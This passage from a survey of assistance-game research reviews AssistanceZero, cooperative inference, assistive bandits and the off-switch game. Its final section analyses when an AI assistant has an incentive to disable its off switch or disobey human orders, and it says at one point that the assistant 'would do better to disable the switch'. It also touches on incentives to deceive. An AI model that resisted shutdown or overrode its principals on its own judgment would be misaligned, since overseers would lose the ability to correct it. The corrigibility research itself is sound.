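Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plans by simulating moves and needs to know what each move leads to. In an assistance game, that depends on the human's next action and on θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. One neural network reads the history h and has four outputs, called heads:

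- a policy, π(aᴿ | h), which suggests actions for the assistant
- a value, V(h), which estimates the future reward
- a prediction of θ, which gives the probability of each block type at every location
- a prediction of the human's next action

The program uses these outputs in a tree search. Each simulated future starts from the current situation and repeatedly picks the assistant's action with the highest score:

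Q(h, aᴿ) + c × π(aᴿ | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ))

Q is the average result of the action in earlier simulations, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and N(h, aᴿ) is the number that then took this action. The second term favours actions that are likely under the policy but that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. The program then draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the value head estimates the rest of the return, and the program updates the averages along the path.

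After each simulated human action, the network predicts the goal again. The search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn, and may find that watching the human longer is better than guessing the goal.

Training moves the policy towards the actions that the search chose most often, and the other three heads towards what happened. This requires the true plan of every training house. An extra penalty keeps the goal prediction from changing too much in response to the latest houses. In a separate test, removing this penalty reduced the assistant's share of the house from about 25% to 18%.

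With the same simulated human as in the PPO experiments, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off search after training and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

### Which human to train with

To choose a model of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant. They compared eight models of human play, including these four:

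| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The models that only pursued the reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Pure imitation models predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. piKL uses tree search to find actions that earn more reward while staying close to the imitator's choices. It matched people's speed and predicted their actions almost as well as imitation did. Assistants trained with the reward-pursuing models were the worst at helping other simulated humans, which is evidence against relying on Boltzmann rationality in tasks like this.

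The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two common ways of training assistants, using the piKL model as the simulated human. One assistant learned to predict the builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other started as a copy of the first and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant, a method called supervised fine-tuning. These two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, and each saved the simulated human about five of its 245 actions. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 66.

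In the final test, 16 people each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions participants needed. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

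AssistanceZero's lead over supervised fine-tuning may not be as large on other tasks. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that had access to every plan. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which are movement. The experiment therefore doesn't test their argument that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive.

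### What an efficient learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, so the assistant tries to learn what each human action means and how best to respond, rather than one lasting goal. Unlike the assistant in CIRL, it also sees the reward after every round.

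They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair is chosen in hindsight, and α is the fraction of its reward that the learners aim for. If regret grows more slowly than T, their average reward eventually reaches at least that fraction of the best pair's average. The algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

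To see where this fraction comes from, suppose six preferences are equally likely and the person has two signals that don't affect the reward. The assistant can make stew, which satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3; curry, which satisfies 4, 5 and 6; or pie, which satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best plan uses one signal for stew and the other for curry, which satisfies all six. A quick method would start with the dish that satisfies the most preferences and then add the one that helps most. It would choose pie first, and adding either of the other dishes would bring the total to only five.

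With k signals, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total, or less than 1/e of it, so the quick method achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total. When the human's actions also affect the reward, a new option still adds less if the assistant already has many good ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to guarantee the same fraction with a more complex method.

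No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists think is possible. Choosing dishes to satisfy as many preferences as possible is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum is NP-hard. An efficient learner with a better guarantee could be used to solve Feige's hard cases. The limit applies to the worst case. Many games are easier, and even the quick method achieved 83% in the example.

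The two players must also coordinate while they learn separately. The human repeatedly calculates a good pair of policies but rarely switches to a new one, and the assistant adapts quickly when the human does switch. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which the human's actions encode the assistant's next policy, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. Like the code Hadfield-Menell imagined for someone in a maze, this one fails if the players don't share it.

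The assistant's part of this is realistic, since it needs to know only its own options and the rewards, but few people would run an optimisation algorithm to decide how to ask for help. The guarantee also assumes that preferences don't depend on what the players do. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the previous rounds, in some games no learner could keep regret from growing in proportion to T.

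Each round also starts afresh, so the assistant can't use one step to gather information for the next, and no mistake has lasting effects. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single fixed preference to future work. The Minecraft game and the original CIRL game are both interactions of that kind.

### Language models and hidden user goals

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train a language model through an assistance game. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it.

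*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar method. It scored each response by simulating the next few turns with a language model that played a user with a hidden goal. The score measured how well the conversation achieved that goal, with a penalty for length and a bonus for being engaging and interactive. The method was used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on writing, coding and mathematics. The version that did best on mathematics solved 16.5% of the problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

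This setup is close to the POMDP that AssistanceZero solves, with a hidden goal, a fixed model of the user and a reward that depends mainly on the true goal. The interactivity bonus differs from that POMDP because it can reward a question that achieves nothing. Also unlike AssistanceZero, the trained model doesn't have to keep an explicit belief about the goal.

Other papers vary what is hidden from the assistant. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions before a second system starts a research task, and treats the user's full intent as a fixed hidden state. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) adds a second part to the hidden state, which tracks how much of the goal the user has revealed or refined. The assistant has to decide when it knows enough to start. This model better describes users who work out what they want along the way, although it still assumes that the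 full specification exists from the beginning.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) explicitly define a conversational assistance game. They argue that existing methods for solving assistance games don't work with goals and actions expressed in ordinary language, so their program plans during the conversation and involves no training. A language model proposes a few possible intents and weights them by how well they fit what the user has said. The program then simulates the user's likely answers and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

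In the kitchen example, after the person takes bread, the helper believes there is a 0.58 probability that they want a sandwich, so acting immediately gives an average reward of 0.58. If a question always reveals what the person wants but reduces the reward by 0.1, asking gives 0.9. But if the person can correct a wrong start, which also reduces the reward by 0.1, acting immediately gives 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.9 ≈ 0.96, so the helper shouldn't ask.

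In a simulated household, this method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, it was the only method tested that needed less clarification in total when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as they reasoned more, apparently because they spent the effort improving their answer to one interpretation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that their planner looks only one exchange ahead. In the household task, it also had to ask all its questions before acting.

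Most of this work relies on simulated users, because reinforcement learning takes more trials than people could reasonably complete, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains. The usual simulator is a language model instructed to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that such models are too cooperative and too well organised, because their developers trained them to be good assistants.

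Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one small model, varying only the simulated user. The judges that set the reward had access to the user's goal, but the assistant did not. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a model role-playing the user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing one did not.

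In this experiment, a language model inferred the goals by summarising what the user seemed to want in each recorded conversation, so judges could reward an assistant for serving a goal the model had misread. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) replaces the judge with the simulated user's own unspoken evaluation, which cuts the computation by more than half. But a user can be wrong about whether a task is finished, so this may bring back the incentive to deceive that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to remove by rewarding the true goal.

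Even an accurate simulator copies how people talked to earlier assistants. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. People who find that a new assistant understands hints may start giving more of them, but a simulator trained on old conversations has no examples of that change.

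## How people signal their goals and how the assistant should read them

Cooperative inference and CIRL both describe partners who take each other's reasoning into account, but they differ in what counts as success and in what the partners can agree on beforehand.

### One demonstration, two ways to score it

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) connects assistance games and cooperative inference through a game with two phases. In the first phase, the human demonstrates a task to show the assistant what they want. In the second phase of an assistance game, the assistant acts, and both players receive the reward it earns. In cooperative inference, the demonstration is the data and the reward function is the hypothesis, so the assistant only names a reward function, and both players are scored on its accuracy.

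*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* describes CIRL as "explicitly centered around" cooperative inference. That description fits the teaching in CIRL, but a demonstration there also changes the world and can reduce the reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by defining the shared reward as the value of the final result minus a penalty for both players' actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the assistance game as cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that don't directly affect the payoffs.

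The paperclip game shows that the two ways of scoring can call for different demonstrations. The person can signal θ, the value of a paperclip, by making two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The assistant's estimate of θ is most accurate if the person divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds and makes one of each whenever θ is in the middle third. But the assistant responds to that signal by making 50 of each, which suits only people who value the two items almost equally. At θ = 0.4, making one of each leads to a total reward of 51, while making two staples leads to 92 staples worth 0.6 each, for a total of 55.2.

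| What the person tries to do | Makes one of each when θ is | Average squared error of the estimate | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the most on their own move | exactly 0.5 | 0.021 | 69.00 |
| Earn the most together | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.015 | 69.27 |
| Make the estimate most accurate | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.009 | 68.11 |

Teaching for accuracy gives the assistant the best estimate, yet the pair earns less than it would if the person didn't teach at all.

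### Blank buttons and coloured ones

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Suppose first that the buttons are blank and differ only in position, one on the left and one on the right. Either button could then mean either object, so every entry in the starting matrix is 1. As with the light in the pet game, cooperative inference turns every entry into ½ and stops there, so the transmission index is ½ × (4 × ½ × ½) = ½.

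If the pair has agreed that left means blue and right means red, both matrices have 1 on the main diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the index is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If the two players follow opposite codes, the index is 0. Yang and colleagues use these three cases to introduce the index. Strangers who each pick a code at random are equally likely to score 1 or 0, so they also average ½.

The standard solution to a CIRL game scores 1 here because it chooses both policies together and so includes a code, which someone must then tell both players. Cooperative inference assumes no agreement on a code, so it stays at ½.

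Suppose the buttons are coloured, and each colour suggests the matching object twice as strongly as the other one, so the matrix has 2 on the main diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Cooperative inference preserves the ratio between the products along the diagonals, which is 4, so its limit has ⅔ and ⅓ in place of 2 and 1. The index rises only to 5/9, or about 0.56. In a CIRL game, the players choose their best options instead of choosing in proportion to the probabilities. The person presses the button that matches the object they want, the robot fetches the likelier object, and the players succeed every time.

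The reversed code, in which blue means red, is also an equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the natural code because it is a focal point, but they do not model how this happens.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

When an assistant reasons about a person who is reasoning about the assistant, the reasoning can continue forever. The coordinator in the previous section avoids this by assuming that both players are rational and agree on their policies before the game. Fisac and colleagues replace that assumption with Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, in which the learner knows that the teacher is noisily rational. They call a human pedagogic if the human considers what the assistant will learn from each action, and an assistant pragmatic if it interprets the human's actions with that in mind.

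Write b for the assistant's belief about θ, and Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for the return the pair can expect from a pair of actions if θ is what the human wants. Three equations then define the equilibrium, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ)

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ × (expected Q at the next step, with belief b′)

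The first equation is the Boltzmann model of the human, and the second is Bayes' rule for the assistant. The assistant chooses the action with the highest expected Q-value under its belief. The model lets the human see this action before choosing their own, because people can usually predict a robot's movement from how it begins.

The equations are circular because the value of an action depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, and that conclusion depends on how valuable the action would be to people with different goals. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating the belief is fixed before planning starts. Here, the program works backwards from the end of the game, and at each step looks for human choices and an interpretation of them that are consistent with each other.

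Cooperative inference has the same circularity, but its teacher prefers data that increase the learner's belief in the truth. In the equilibrium, the human instead prefers actions with higher Q, so they teach only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will earn more reward.

Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. The literal pair consisted of an assistant that used ordinary IRL and a human who ignored what it would infer. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal:

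| Human's β | Literal pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A human with β = 2.5 makes many mistakes, but did as well with a pragmatic assistant as a perfectly rational human did with a literal assistant. In a simpler game, the assistant starts with the wrong belief that the human wants salad, and the human waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic assistant concludes that the human wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have preferred to add the spinach. A literal assistant sees the same actions but doesn't make this inference.

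These simulated humans behaved exactly as the assistant assumed, and they knew what it believed. The method is still about as hard as solving a POMDP, so it becomes impractical in large games.

### A belief the person cannot correct

Nine years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games in which one further round of reasoning is enough. In their example, a person and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. One shape, an L, needs one more block on top and one at the side. The other is wider and needs both blocks at the side. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

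A literal assistant assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always place the third block at the side. Someone who wants the L could start with either block, so they would choose the side half the time. If b is the assistant's initial belief in the wide shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes a person who never makes mistakes. With b = 0.2, the assistant's belief that the person wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3. It still considers the L more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the assistant is certain they want an L and adds a block at the side, so someone who wants the wide shape gets an L either way.

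The ceiling reaches ½ when b = 1/3. Below that value, the person cannot correct the assistant in this step, even though the assistant is uncertain and follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

Now suppose the person plans for a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the assistant, it follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person's expected rewards are:

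| Third block | If the person wants the wide shape | If the person wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now has a reason to start with the top, because a top block makes the assistant more certain of the L and so less likely to spoil it. Only a person who wants the wide shape still prefers the side. If people always choose their better option, a pragmatic assistant that sees a side block can be certain the person wants the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that was before, and will complete it with its next block.

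This solves the problem of choosing a code when people with different goals would behave differently even when alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare that solitary behaviour to a focal point, since both players can use it to settle what each action means. This approach would not help with the blank buttons, because someone acting alone has no reason to prefer either one.

### What the one-round result requires

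Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. A pedagogic human's best actions for one goal must not overlap with those for any other goal. After signalling the goal with any of these actions, the pair must also still be able to get as much reward as a team that knew the goal from the start. They prove that one round of reasoning then gives an optimal equilibrium for the whole game, in which the pair does as well as a fully informed team.

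Checking the conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. This is much faster than planning over beliefs, but the first condition is hard to meet because a single step cannot separate more goals than the human has actions. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because θ can take infinitely many values and making one of each usually reduces the person's reward slightly.

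The result also assumes that people optimise almost perfectly. In the block example with b = 0.2, a side block raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape to 0.95 if the person's β is 10, but only to 0.71 if β is 5 and 0.31 if β is 1.

The person also has to imagine a literal assistant that makes mistakes. If it never made any, someone who wanted the L would earn 2 with either block and have no reason to signal. The more reliable the imagined assistant, the smaller the advantage of starting with the top, and the more precisely people must respond to that advantage. If the imagined assistant has β = 1, the person needs a β of about 2.7 for a side block to make the wide shape the more likely one. If it has β = 5, the person needs about 20. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worked out these trade-offs in theory and simulation but did not test how closely people meet them.

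### When the person is not signalling

The pragmatic assistant treats a side block as a request for the wide shape. If the person wants an L and is simply building it in whatever order comes to hand, this is a mistake. The average rewards in the block game, when 20% of people want the wide shape and the assistant knows this, are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |
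| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every common-payoff game. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the assistant's best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds by the definition of a pedagogic human, and the third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal assistant with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal human. The proof allows for irrational people, since H₁ only has to improve on H₀. It also applies whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the assistant's inference.

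The theorem compares two mistakes, so it doesn't determine which assistant a designer should build for a mixed group. In the block game, the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic. If only 1% of people wanted the wide shape, that threshold would rise to about 98%, because nearly all literal people would want an L and the pragmatic assistant would give half of them the wrong shape.

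### What people did

Milli and Dragan tested both assistants on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own moves. The other group also earned money for the points scored by a learner, who would watch the demonstration and then cross a different grid. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk over the same safe tiles repeatedly.

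The pragmatic assistant inferred the reward less accurately than the literal assistant from people who were not teaching, as the theorem suggests. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers it did better than the literal assistant, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model of them. Milli and Dragan had taken that model from cognitive science and used the settings that best matched the human demonstrations.

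One reason may be that some of the teachers didn't behave as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the second. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people were pedagogic, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

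A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, but giving the pragmatic assistant this mixture did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose three people want a sandwich, and two start with bread and one with meat. Six others want soup, and two start with meat and four with a tomato. Model A correctly assumes that people who want soup start with meat a third of the time, while Model B assumes two thirds. Both models correctly assume that people who want a sandwich start with meat a third of the time.

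Model A predicts the nine choices better. But meat is the only ambiguous ingredient, and if the assistant starts with even odds and sees someone take it, model A leaves the assistant undecided between the two meals. Model B puts the probability of soup at ⅔, which is the true proportion among the people who took meat. Model B's error happens to cancel the assistant's mistaken assumption that both meals are equally popular. With the right prior, model A would also give ⅔. A more accurate model of behaviour can therefore make inferences worse when the assistant's other assumptions are wrong.

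Recent experiments with the roles reversed further support the idea that people signal. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people place identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze to help someone else work out which door each key opened. Their choices had a correlation of 0.954 with a model that balanced informative placement against a short walk, compared with 0.316 for a model that considered only the walk. Another 50 people then judged which key opened which door. When a key was equally far from two doors, they still often favoured one, as if they reasoned that a helpful designer would have used a clearer tray for the other door.

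The literal model of these readers did nearly as well as the pragmatic one, with a correlation of 0.906 compared with 0.949. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a literal reader loses little when the other person signals. The comparison uses averages over many people, so it can't show whether a few of them ignored the partner, which seems to have hurt the pragmatic assistant in the grid experiment.

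People can also work out what a machine leaves unsaid. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested an assistant whose alerts in a simulated drone task left out what users could infer. People understood these alerts under time pressure and preferred them to more explicit ones.

### A reply about control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by instead comparing assistants on how much control they give people. They argue that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. In the block game, a person with a pragmatic assistant can get either shape, whatever the assistant believed at first, but a person with a literal assistant cannot get the wide shape if b is below 1/3.

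Both sides are right about the block game. The literal assistant gets a higher average reward with people who aren't signalling, but the pragmatic assistant is the only one people can always correct. This control is more useful to someone who knows how the assistant will respond. A daily user may soon learn to start an L from the top, but a first-time user who places a block at the side can get a shape they didn't want. The reply includes no experiment with people, so how quickly they would learn this is unknown.

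Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach instead of making them read more into what people do. A simpler assistant might be better if it helps people understand what it will infer. In both proposals, much depends on whether people can predict the assistant's response.

### People who are still finding out what they want

So far we have assumed that the human knows θ and only needs to convey it. Lawrence Chan and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, and the assistant chooses that option or another. The person then sees the reward, but the assistant sees only the suggestions and its own choices.

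If the person already knows what they like and makes only occasional random mistakes, the assistant can choose whatever the person suggests most often. The total reward lost to wrong choices then stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose coffee is always worth 0.5, while tea is worth 1 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who suggests whichever drink has had the best average so far may get one bad cup of tea and suggest coffee from then on. If the assistant settles on coffee too, the person never finds out that tea is better, and the pair loses 0.3 per drink on average.

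An assistant that models the person as still learning can serve tea again. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far, there is an assistant whose average loss per round goes to zero. This assistant keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses the person's most frequent suggestion.

People who learn better by themselves aren't necessarily easier to help. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an option after a reward and switches at random after a failure. If each reward is 0 or 1, they never stop making bad choices, because even the best option sometimes fails. But the assistant can infer from each suggestion they make whether the last choice succeeded. It therefore has all the person's information and can use it to follow the best known strategy for the bandit problem.

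Chan and colleagues trained assistants for games with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each one changed the total reward of a simulated person, compared with no assistance:

| How the person chooses | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes the person usually picks the best average so far | Assistant that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
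| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still prove good | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

When the assistant had the correct model of the learner, win-stay, lose-shift lost 3.5 over the game compared with always choosing the best option. The best learner without help lost 3.2. The near-optimal learner did worse with assistance because the assistant's training was imperfect. An assistant that copied the learner's every suggestion would have done no harm. The middle column suggests that a simple model of learning can help several kinds of learner even when it is wrong about how they learn. This isn't guaranteed, since a model of the near-optimal learner made the results worse for most of the others.

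Across the strategies tested, the assisted pair lost less reward when the person's first five suggestions revealed more about which option was best (correlation −0.82). The person can use suggestions in this game as signals without giving up reward, because the assistant can override them. In another version, where the two took turns and every choice took effect, switching options only to report a failure could reduce reward, which made win-stay, lose-shift much less appealing.

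The assistant could also decide when to let the person choose. It learned to first try options on the person's behalf, then watch what they chose, and finally take the option that seemed best. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

Chan has since reviewed the paper in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He considers its main result to be the proof that ignoring a person's learning can do lasting harm, but he thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He also regrets the lack of human data and notes that the paper does not show how to build a model of a person's learning into a practical algorithm. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid uncertain rewards. In this version, the assistant can see which kind of reward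 each option gives and must learn how much the person values each kind.

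## Deference to the human, and what happens when the model is wrong

An assistant that misreads its user may still be safe to use if the user can stop it. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent the user from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Assistance games suggest a way around the problem, because an assistant that is unsure what the user wants can learn something from the user's decision to stop it.

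### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. An assistant has a plan worth U to the person. It can carry out the plan immediately without consulting the person, for a reward of U; switch itself off, for a reward of 0; or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead, for a reward of U, or switches it off, for a reward of 0.

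Suppose the assistant believes the plan is worth +50 with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 on average. A person who knows what the plan is worth will approve it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 on average. The difference of 16 is the expected loss that the person prevents by stopping the plan when it is bad.

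In general, the assistant's incentive to defer to a person who never errs is

Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

where E stands for the average. In the example these two numbers are 30 and 16. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

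The person's choice has to depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch with probability q, waiting would be worth only 14 × (1 − q), and the assistant would do better to disable the switch.

The argument has several premises:

- The assistant's only objective is the person's reward.
- The person knows what the plan is worth to them and decides accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The assistant's belief is sound, and includes the possibility that the plan is bad.
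- The assistant has no other way to learn what the person wants.
- The assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't.
- A single number captures how good the plan is for the person.

Shah doubts whether a trained network would pursue the intended objective, and this doubt applies to the first premise. The other premises can fail even if developers get the objective right.

### People who make mistakes

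Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. They then approve the good plan with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 50 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 40 × e = 30 − 46e

This is more than 14 only if e is below 16/46, or about 0.35. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the calculation for any belief and any error rates. The tolerance for error shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

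| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if e = 0 | Deferring pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 | 30 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 40 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | never |

The table also shows how large a penalty the assistant would accept for asking. If interrupting the person carries a penalty of 5, an assistant that is 60% sure should still ask, but one that is 95% sure should not, even if the person never errs. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, examined the premise that asking carries no penalty, and later work credits them with showing that the main results of the off-switch game require it.

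A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, because people are less likely to err when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used the Boltzmann model. With β = 0.05, a person would stop the good plan about 8% of the time and approve the bad one about 12% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 25.8. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer becomes

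Δ = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the assistant's best guess)

The approval curve gives the probability that the person approves a plan of a given value, and it is steep if their decisions respond strongly to that value. The last term is the loss the assistant would expect if the person overruled it at random. Deference therefore requires enough uncertainty to make up for the person's errors.

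Sometimes an assistant should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

A designer could try to guarantee deference by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect for a population of customers with different preferences. The assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

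### When obedience costs value

An off switch lets the person say only yes or no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes another assistance game, in which the person orders a particular action at every step and the assistant decides whether to follow the order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best assistant always obeys if and only if the person always gives the best order. If the person makes mistakes, an assistant that learns from many orders can work out what they generally want and recognise an order that doesn't fit. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are right. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

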